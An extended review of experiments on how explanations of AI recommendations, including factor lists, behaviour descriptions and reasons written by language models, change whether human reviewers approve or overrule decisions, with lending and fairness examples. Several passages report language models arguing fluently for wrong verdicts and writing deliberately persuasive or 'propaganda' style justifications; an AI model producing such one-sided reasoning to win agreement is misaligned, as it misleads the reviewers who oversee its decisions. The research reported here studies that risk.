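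The allocators at Tapestry also knew what went into the readable model, but they still overruled it unwisely. They may have had fewer useful facts of their own. Knowing the inputs helps a reviewer who has heard about the employer's closure, but it can also encourage a reviewer who has only a theory.

Reviewers can also learn directly where a system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested *behaviour descriptions*, which state how a system performs on a particular kind of case and need not mention its method. Each of the 225 participants classified 30 items in one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. They worked alone, with an AI's answers, or with those answers and behaviour descriptions. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right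 on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two problem categories. The descriptions appeared only on those ten items, with text such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People who saw the descriptions judged hotel reviews and birds more accurately than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds, allowing for chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90 per cent accurate. The descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task above that of people who saw only the AI's answers.

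Descriptions of the AI's behaviour helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse at identifying these than people with no AI, because they followed its mistakes. Those who also read that the AI often confused the two kinds did significantly better than people who saw only its answers. The descriptions had no such effect in the categories of hotel reviews that the AI often got wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people there didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, reversing its answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Participants either missed this or didn't believe the figure. They had some reason to doubt it, since the researchers had told everyone with an AI that it was 90 per cent accurate, though its true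 accuracy over the 30 items was 73 per cent.

Cabrera and colleagues also report that the descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items, though the difference from people who saw only the AI's answers was not statistically significant. Relying more on the AI for these items would be reasonable, because if most of the mistakes carry a warning, an answer without one is more likely to be right.

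A good behaviour description can therefore leave the approval rate unchanged. Suppose a reviewer without descriptions accepts 16 of the 20 ordinary answers and 8 of the 10 troublesome ones. With descriptions, she accepts 19 and 5. The total is 24 out of 30 both times, although she now makes much better use of the AI. Questionnaires might not detect the improvement either. In all three tasks, the descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

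A behaviour description could cover borderline decisions as one kind of case. A lender might tell its officers that recommendations to approve applicants who score between 58 and 62 are right only 55 per cent of the time. An officer would then have good reason to rely less on the score, but if she reversed all of these recommendations, she would be right only 45 per cent of the time. She will make better decisions only if she has information about the applicant that the model lacks.

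## When the way a decision was reached is a reason to reject it

Suppose the lender tells its officers that the model takes five points off every woman's score. The model then recommends refusing a woman who scored 58, two points below the cutoff. The officer reviewing her file may decline to approve the refusal, even if women have repaid this lender less often than men and the penalty therefore makes the scores more accurate. She has understood the method correctly and thinks a lender shouldn't treat women this way, even to improve its predictions. If the officer is right, some effects of a method description shouldn't be counted as sway.

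### The argument in premises

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects the reasons philosophers have given for requiring explanations of high-stakes AI decisions. Buijsman asks whether organisations may use systems that nobody can explain, but the same reasons support an argument about reviewers:

1. An organisation owes people a fair procedure as well as a correct result.
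2. The fairness of a procedure depends partly on what counted for or against the person.
3. A reviewer who approves a decision shares responsibility for the procedure that produced it.
4. Therefore, a true account of the procedure can give her a good reason to reject a decision, even an accurate one.

Some philosophers deny that the procedure matters apart from its results. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman discusses, hold that doctors may use a reliable system even if nobody can explain its outputs. London argues that putting explanations before accuracy harms patients because more illnesses go undiagnosed. London adds that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. Buijsman compares this view to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, which holds that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

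But a defendant should have the chance to speak even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing her. Vredenburgh makes the related point that people need explanations to plan how to meet the rules and to get mistakes corrected. If the lender refused a woman because of her debts, she can pay them off and apply again, but she can do nothing if it refused her because she is a woman. This is true even if the two rules refuse exactly the same people.

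The premise is less persuasive for a cancer scan. Patient and doctor want the same thing from it, and most patients would presumably choose a scan that misses fewer tumours over one that comes with reasons. The premise is convincing for loans, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for a fair procedure.

Buijsman also argues that explanations should matter to people who care only about results, because an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. These results show that how hard reviewers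 think affects their decisions, but they don't show that explanations make reviewers think harder.

Buijsman concedes that lists of factors have brought little or no improvement, but suggests that this is because the lists failed to make people understand the systems. The experiments on apartment prices count against this defence, since the people who understood the model best were often worse at resisting its mistakes. The argument from fair procedure is stronger because it doesn't depend on explanations improving results.

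Krishnan, another critic, objects that an auditor can find out whether a model discriminates from the pattern of its results, without knowing how it works. That may be enough to judge the lender as a whole. But a higher overall refusal rate for women doesn't show whether sex counted against this applicant, and she can hardly dispute the reasoning in her own case without knowing what it was.

It can also be fair for a model to consider sex. Suppose women with short credit histories repay more often than men with equally short ones. A model that ignores sex will then underrate those women. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite earlier research showing that ignoring sensitive facts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fair. An officer therefore needs to know how the model uses an applicant's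 sex, and she may not be able to learn this from seeing "sex" in a list.

The premise about shared responsibility is the easiest to dispute, and Buijsman doesn't defend it. A lender may ask its officers only to check the figures and leave the choice of model to its managers. If one officer overrules the penalty in her own files, the penalty stays in the model and women whose files went to a colleague don't benefit. That is a good reason to report the penalty as well as overrule it, but it doesn't justify approving the refusal, at least when the unfairness is as serious as sex discrimination, which a lender can't make acceptable by narrowing an officer's job description.

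Even if all the premises are true, they justify only some changes in approval. A woman who scored 58 would have passed without the five-point penalty, so the officer has a reason to reject the refusal. A woman who scored 40 would have failed anyway, and one who scored 66 passed despite the penalty, so it is no reason to reject the recommendation in either case. If officers who learn about the penalty start rejecting recommendations of every kind, part of that change is probably sway.

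### Real loans and unwelcome explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people act on this kind of objection when money is at stake. Participants recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender and could determine what happened to real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers. The AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and give half of them a stake in repayment. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and the other was offered a dollar that depended on repayment.

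Chan planned three explanations that differed only in how they explained the case. All had the same vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. One gave only this description, another added the financial factors that had counted against the high-risk borrower, and the third included race and gender along with those factors. The AI had put the borrowers in opposite classes, so the loans were not borderline by score. But the choice set profit against equal treatment, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

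When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem also gives this as a 40.6 per cent relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of participants still didn't move that way. The result was the same after allowing for how accurate participants expected the AI to be, which suggests they objected to the method rather than doubted the prediction.

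The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants asked for the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap in avoiding the explanation was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness.

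Chan found that the effect faded when the explanation was framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. This suggests that participants weren't skipping the explanation simply because the prediction was all they needed to earn the bonus, since they would then have skipped any explanation. The plan for hiding demographics was to replace race and gender with whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. When other participants could reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted biased recommendations, they imposed penalties 51 per cent higher on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part.

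These results make approval rates hard to interpret when explanations are optional. If a lender gives its officers a button marked "Why?" and pays them based on loan repayment, a high approval rate may mean that the officers don't object to the method, or that they didn't press the button.

People sometimes avoid explanations for a more innocent reason. In a second experiment, with no conflict between fairness and profit, the AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more useful, since it could now show whether the AI had penalised a harmless gap, but participants offered 25.6 per cent less for it. Their offers rose only when Chan guided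 them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. They had useful knowledge but didn't see how to combine it with the AI's, like forecasters who don't know which facts a model already includes.

### Overrides that follow the words

People who object to a method may still be bad at spotting which of its decisions are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues showed 600 online participants the same 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and asked whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Eight of the recommendations, which were also the same for everyone, were right. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights on words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

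The researchers had built two models that used different words but agreed about all 14 people, so the highlights showed words that really affected each model's decisions. The researchers also left out biographies that the models had classified with high confidence, so the cases were closer to borderline than in most experiments of this kind, although some may still have been easy for people.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted (p = 0.005), but they were no better at choosing when to do so. They rejected significantly more correct recommendations than participants who saw no highlights (p = 0.012), and the ratio of correct overrides to incorrect ones didn't improve. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, at 59.5 per cent with no highlights, 56.9 per cent with job-related ones and 58.0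 per cent with gendered ones.

The choice of biographies made it hard for people to improve accuracy by objecting to stereotypes in general. The AI called six women teachers and six men professors, and it was right about three people in each group. Someone who overrode all 12 of these recommendations would have been right six times, the same as someone who accepted them all. If the AI had been more accurate, overriding them on principle would have made the results worse.

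The objection did change who suffered from the mistakes. With no highlights, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, but only 22 per cent of the men. That 19-point gap shrank to about 10 points among participants who saw gendered words highlighted, and grew among those who saw job-related words highlighted.

The gendered highlights swayed people, but they also gave them relevant evidence about the model. Someone who learns that a model identifies professors partly by the word "husband" has a reason to doubt its competence as well as its fairness. She can sensibly rely on it less, even if she can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

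The job-related highlights are more worrying. The recommendations and their stereotyped errors were the same, but participants who saw these highlights rated the procedure's fairness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 among those who saw gendered words highlighted. The job-related group also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw no highlights (p = 0.011). Across the two groups with highlights, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 per cent of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31 per cent. The ratings were unrelated to how well people chose which recommendations to override.

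### What makes a decision seem fair

Earlier researchers mostly asked people how just a decision seemed, not whether they would approve it. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three studies using fictional cases in which an automated system decided against someone, for example about a loan, a promotion or a frozen bank account. They compared four styles of explanation, including a list of factors with the influence of each. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect it had. A loan officer normally sees one style all day, so a preference found in side-by-side comparisons may not affect her much.

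*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) summarises a later study of the same explanation styles by Dodge and colleagues. Local explanations, such as the outcomes of similar cases, helped people notice that a system had treated some cases less fairly than others. But global explanations, which described how the factors influenced decisions, made people more confident that they understood the system and made it seem fairer. The paper also describes a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that explaining a system's general decision process didn't raise its perceived fairness. This is one of the few results about describing a system's method, though it too concerns opinions.

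Whether a reader can find a fault also depends on which facts the text includes. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) sets out an experiment by the UK's financial regulator, in which people judged whether five AI-assisted credit card decisions were correct. Two of them were. In the others, the algorithm had used wrong data, relied too much on one fact or ignored a relevant one. The regulator calculated that it needed 8,860 participants to detect differences of five percentage points, and divided them among four versions of the lender's letter:

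- the applicant's data, with averages for past applicants
- the facts that the algorithm used, with their importance and direction
- those facts, with the averages as well
- all of this, plus the rule that the algorithm applied

Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of these letters is better than none. It doesn't single out borderline decisions either. The applicant whom the lender rightly rejected had four debt collection accounts, while the average was 0.1.

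The first version of that applicant's letter listed six facts, including her income and the 96 per cent of her credit limit already in use, but warned that the algorithm might not have considered them all, so a reader can't tell which ones mattered. The second version listed only the debt collection accounts, so a reader can't see what the algorithm left out. To notice that an algorithm has ignored something relevant, a reader would need both lists or would have to think of the missing fact herself.

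### A list that leaves out sex

Now suppose the lender removes sex from its model and uses career breaks instead. The text under a refusal reads: "Counted in favour: income, low debt. Counted against: career break, one late payment." Every item is true, and the list correctly shows what produced the score.

Suppose also that half of the lender's past borrowers were women, and that 60 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men had taken a career break. The women repaid 80 per cent of their loans and the men 90 per cent, perhaps because the lender used to charge women more. Among both women and men, those who had taken a break repaid as often as those who hadn't.

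| Share of loans repaid | Career break | No career break |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 80% |
| Men | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone | 81% | 87% |

About 92 per cent of the borrowers with a career break were women, so as a group they repaid less often. A model trained on these loans without data on sex will therefore count a break against an applicant, although the break indicates only that she is probably a woman. An officer who would have refused to sign if the list had included "sex: female" reads "career break", thinks that a lender might sensibly consider it, and so approves a method she would reject.

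The usual checks won't help the officer, because the file confirms that the applicant took a career break and the model is more accurate with this factor than without it. She needs to know how closely career breaks are linked to sex, and whether they predict repayment among women and among men separately. If they predict it within each group, the lender has a better reason to use them. But the penalty would still fall mostly on women, and reasonable officers could disagree about whether to accept it.

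If officers approve more of these refusals with the list than with no explanation, at least part of the increase is sway. The list may reassure them because it doesn't mention sex, but the omission is no evidence that the model treats women and men alike. An officer who has never heard of stand-ins might be excused for thinking it is, but the lender that wrote the list has less of an excuse.

People object to proxies when they recognise them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Perceptions of fairness of algorithmic decision making* (2020) reports that participants thought it unfair to base loan decisions on information that could serve as a proxy. But Goyal and colleagues found that proxies are difficult to recognise in a list of facts about an applicant. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. To real loan records, they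 added either the applicant's sex or the university the applicant had attended, which was sometimes a women's college and so could reveal the applicant's sex. They trained the AI to be biased, so that in each set of ten applicants it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had influenced the prediction. The researchers didn't select borderline applicants.

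Participants were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair when the chart showed sex, but not when it showed the university. In both cases, though, people who saw the chart predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who didn't see it. Some took the chart as information about the colleges. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

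Participants in the study by Goyal and colleagues recognised the bias against women and followed it more closely, while Chan's participants overrode a similar bias. This may be because the two groups answered different questions. Chan's participants decided who would get a loan, and they could consistently think that a woman was a worse risk and that the lender should still treat her equally. Goyal and colleagues asked for a prediction of repayment. Objecting to penalising women doesn't give a participant a reason to predict that they will repay, and a participant could even take the chart as evidence that they won't. Reviewers may therefore respond differently to the same explanation depending on whether the lender asks them "Is this prediction right?" or "Should we refuse this loan?"

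The charts also raised accuracy, measured against right answers that Goyal and colleagues had to estimate. Their estimates included the link between sex and repayment that they had built into the data, so participants who followed the bias got some credit for accuracy.

Before the second set of ten applicants, all participants learned that the model had favoured men, and some of those whose model used the university also learned which colleges were associated with women. People with charts then made more favourable predictions for women. Where the model used the university, this narrowed the gap between women and men, and telling people about both the bias and the colleges lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Every group was warned about the bias, so some of the change may have come from practice or from the fairness questions everyone had answered by then. People who had both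 the chart and the warning made decisions no fairer than those of people who had neither, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart.

Buijsman would avoid the problem by changing what the AI is used for. At one health insurer, a system automatically pays claims that score high enough, and employees judge the rest without help from the AI. Nobody has to approve a machine's refusal, and every claimant who is turned down can ask a person for the reasons. If the score relied on a proxy for sex, it could still harm women, because more of them would have to wait for an employee while men were paid at once. But the employee wouldn't be given a list of reasons for refusing them.

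## Reasons written by language models

The list of factors under the career-break refusal could include only facts that had changed the score. A language model writing a paragraph of reasons can use any fact in the file, leave out any other, and present each one as a strength or a weakness.

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece from those its training has made likely to follow the text so far. If the text begins with "Refuse", the model is likely to continue with reasons for refusing, because supporting reasons usually follow a verdict in the writing it learned from. Developers typically train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which favours prose that people find clear and convincing. Nothing in this process makes the explanation less fluent when the verdict is wrong.

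Readers can still catch some mistakes. An argument for a wrong answer in arithmetic must contain a false step, which a careful reader may find. But a model may be able to argue for either side of a borderline decision using only true statements. It can support approving the loan applicant who scored 61 by citing "only one late payment", or support refusal by citing "a late payment as recently as last spring", and both descriptions are true.

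Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far such arguments move people. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write one argument for and one against each of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Half of the answers were correct. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The model supported the answer "bedroom" by saying that a bedroom is a private space, and opposed it by saying that people in many households share one. Five people rated each answer with each version of the text, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings for two sets of questions.

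| | No text | Case for | Case against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Oddly, right answers were rated lower with a case in their favour than with no text. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" undersells it. But the ratings with no text came from an earlier study, so small differences from that column may have other causes. The other columns are easier to compare. Ratings were about 0.9 points higher with the case for an answer than with the case against it, and this gap was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

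A model's reasons for a wrong verdict also tend to fit that verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests language models that judge responses. When a model's verdict was wrong, people who read only its written reasons could identify that verdict in 87 per cent of cases. The reasons pointed to the right verdict in just 2 per cent. These readers hadn't seen the responses, so they couldn't check the reasons against the facts. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons support the conclusion will miss most of these mistakes.

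People may be less persuasive when they argue for things that aren't true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human persuaders with a language model, and found that arguing for the truth helped the humans most clearly. They did worst when they argued for false claims that they believed were false. A colleague's half-hearted memo can therefore be a useful warning, which a reviewer may not get from a language model.

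### Neutral, persuasive and extreme reasons

If fluent reasons can support a wrong verdict, more persuasive ones might do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year, using old census records adjusted for inflation. The other half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. In each task, 40 people saw the prediction alone, and three further groups of 40 saw it with one of these kinds of text:

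- a neutral explanation
- an explanation in "a persuasive style"
- an explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style"

The researchers used only cases where all three instructions produced the same prediction, and the three kinds of text were about equally long. They didn't select borderline cases, though the tasks were fairly hard. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67 to 69 per cent of the time for students and 72 to 76 per cent for incomes.

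The texts show how easily a model can explain away an inconvenient fact. One woman in the census worked only 28 hours a week, which should count against a high income. In the neutral text, GPT-4o wrote that executives often receive bonuses and stock options as well. In the persuasive text, it wrote that short hours could imply a high hourly wage, and in the extreme text it called them "a strategic choice". One student's parents had both finished high school but gone no further. The persuasive text describes this as a disadvantage the student has overcome, and the extreme text presents it as proof of a family that values education.

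Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive reasons would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive reasons was not quite significant, and reliance was lower again with extreme reasons. Perhaps people didn't find the extreme texts convincing. One of them ends with the claim that any other view of the student is "a baseless attack", which would make many readers suspicious. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extreme texts.

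The researchers then separated GPT-4o's right predictions from its wrong ones. Reasons seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why people followed a fairly accurate system more often without becoming more accurate. But this analysis was exploratory, and Marusich and colleagues report no significance test for it. About 30 per cent of people did better than the AI with the prediction alone or with neutral reasons, compared with 23 per cent with persuasive reasons and 24 per cent with extreme ones, but this difference was not significant.

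The experiment's small size could also explain the result for accuracy more simply. Suppose the system is right 70 per cent of the time, and reasons raise acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike by five percentage points. Accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people in each condition making 20 predictions each, the standard error of the difference between two conditions' accuracy is at least about 1.6 points. The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain, so it can't show that the extra reliance was mostly misplaced.

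Two features of the design make the effect of the reasons hard to isolate. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only after it finished, so those with reasons had more time to study the facts. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could discover how often GPT-4o was wrong. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting texts differed in broadly the same way on automated measures of persuasiveness, but nobody tested them on people.

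### More agreement without better judgement

The used-car experiment seems to contradict that exploratory finding. Explanations raised acceptance by 4.7 percentage points when the advice was right and by 2.3 points when it was wrong, and only the first increase was statistically significant. But Mishra and colleagues directly compared the two effects and found no evidence that they differed (p = 0.387). Participants also saw three times as much right advice as wrong, so a change in their acceptance of right advice was easier to detect.

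Participants also made more correct decisions with explanations, but following this AI more often would have improved their accuracy whatever the reason. They overrode about 31 per cent of its advice, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, the gain was 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. If it had been right only 25 per cent of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy by about half a point.

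*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided reasons with arguments for and against. The researchers gave high school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The problems had definite answers, but few participants could work them out. Each condition had about 25 people. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, partly calculated from the published figures, along with discrimination (d′) and the approval threshold (c).

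| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| With reasons in favour | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| With reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, when people saw reasons only in favour of an answer, acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell. These figures don't quite support the paper's description of such reasons as "persuasive but not informative". One-sided reasons may have informed people almost as much as two-sided ones did, while also making them more lenient. Two-sided reasons didn't change people's threshold for accepting an answer. With so few people in each group, these differences could easily be chance.

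Two-sided reasons may lower people's ratings of right answers that are obvious. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, people who read the cases for and against rated right answers at 3.5, compared with 4.2 in the earlier study without any text. A model that always writes a case against a decision may make clear decisions look borderline.

### No change, and one large improvement

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that written reasons had no significant effect on whether people used an AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to check eight claims with help from a small language model from 2024, which gave the correct verdict on half of them. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone saw how certain the model was and could click to open two documents of evidence. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read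 reasons for the model's uncertainty, and the third read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty, which is close to an empty explanation.

People used the verdict 57.8 per cent of the time when they saw reasons for it, 51.8 per cent when they saw reasons for the uncertainty, and 54.2 per cent when they saw only the restatement (p = 0.16). They rated both kinds of reasons as more helpful than the restatement. In the two groups that read reasons, 57 and 55 per cent of people opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw only the restatement. Warren and colleagues think having the evidence at hand protected people from relying too much on the AI. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would have relied on the AI more without it.

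*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* found even less change. Its 16 participants, all hospital staff, accepted an average of 4.44 of six suggested shift changes without explanations and 4.50 with them. Participants liked the explanations, but questionnaires about trust and user experience showed no significant differences. The explanations were phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing" from a rule-based program, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paragraphs from a language model. A study this small could also have missed a change of half a suggestion.

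Explanations can also make people surer of their answers without making the answers better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students answer visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy at the three stages was 37.0, 49.8 and 48.8 per cent, and confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The rise in confidence after the explanation was significant (p = 0.010). But the figures combine paragraphs from a language model with heat maps of the puzzle. The explanation also always came last, so a third look at the puzzle might have raised confidence without it.

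The same researchers got a different result with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right six times out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also read its reasons got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent for the AI alone. Reasons raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of students who found the right answer from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Explanations by human experts helped much less, and students who read those got 55.5 per cent right.

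This is good evidence that a language model's reasons can inform people, although each group had only 20 students. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal question better than a visual puzzle. Readers of a logic question can also check each step of the argument against the passage. Even so, students who saw the reasons left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

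### Length and format

Language models tend to write at length. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the model's messages were about four times as long as the human persuaders'. A longer text may contain more arguments, but it may also look as if more work went into it, or take up time the reader would have spent on the case.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of presenting the same kind of information. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw a prediction from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. Some got no explanation. The others saw how much each fact about the student had mattered to the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or written text. People spent about twice as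 long on their second answer with highlights as with no explanation, and four times as long with the text. When the AI disagreed with them, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 and the chart by about 5, while highlights had no significant effect.

Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. They had become much more willing to follow the AI but could barely tell when it was right. People with experience were more sceptical, switching 51 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong.

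These figures come from an exploratory analysis with a serious weakness. The comparison isn't properly randomised, because Spillner and colleagues tested the text and the chart in a later round than the other two versions, with a different AI. The estimate for the text is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 22 times the odds. The text described the weights of facts, so it was closer to a list of factors than to a language model's argument.

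Many people don't read explanations closely. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, though, and participants generally spent about half as long on an explanation when the AI agreed with them. A reviewer may likewise skim the reasons for decisions she expected and read the others closely.

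People tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its explanations, according to a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, which Marusich and colleagues cite. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, length alone can't explain the apparent drop in reliance on extreme reasons, since the neutral texts were about as long.

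### Agreeing with the reasons or with the decision

People can accept a decision but dislike the reasons for it, or like the reasons but reject the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In the study, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. To make sure the dilemmas were borderline, the researchers kept only those that two language models rated as open to reasonable disagreement.

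One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. Suppose someone's questionnaire shows that she values caring for others above achievement, which favours the party. The advisers would then reply as follows:

- Go, because being there shows that you care.
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you will be a better friend in the long run if you don't overextend yourself.

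Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent.

Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative that appeals to their own values. The set of choices may have exaggerated this preference, because only one adviser offered the other side, while two supported the favoured decision and split 60 per cent of the choices between them. Comparing these two is most relevant to approval, because they recommended the same decision for different reasons. The gap between their shares was 1.9 percentage points and not significant (p = 0.54), so there is little sign that reasons matching people's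 values made the same recommendation more attractive.

When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, they no longer preferred the one with the opposite decision. They turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and in 38 per cent of choices about which adviser could act for them. However, participants were choosing advisers rather than approving decisions. The "favoured" decision was also inferred from the questionnaire, and a person who generally values care above achievement might still have stayed at home.

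### Why the results differ

The table shows how reasons in favour of the AI's answer changed behaviour in four of these experiments. The first figure in each pair is without reasons and the second is with them. For the logic questions, catching a wrong answer also meant finding the right one.

| Task | AI right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | 75% | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
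| Fact-checking | 50% | 73% → 76% | 64% → 61% |
| Engineering exam | 50% | 61% → 75% | 47% → 42% |
| Logic questions | 60% | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

The results in the first two rows are more alike than the researchers' conclusions suggest. Reasons raised overall acceptance by about 4 percentage points in both, but the effect was statistically significant only in the used-car experiment. That experiment had 240 people making 16 decisions each, while the fact-checking comparison had 138 people making eight each. Some of the null results may therefore be small effects that the experiments couldn't detect.

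The logic questions are an exception, probably because students could check the AI's argument against the passage. The graduates with the engineering problems often couldn't judge whether a step was sound, and car buyers couldn't prove that a price was too high. People's starting point matters less than one might expect. Without reasons, participants accepted a similar share of right answers to the logic questions and the engineering problems, but reasons helped them catch mistakes only in the logic questions.

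Still, unsure people may follow the AI regardless of the explanation, as in the nurse-scheduling study. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, before students had seen any explanation, the least confident adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when it differed from their own, compared with 36 per cent for the most confident.

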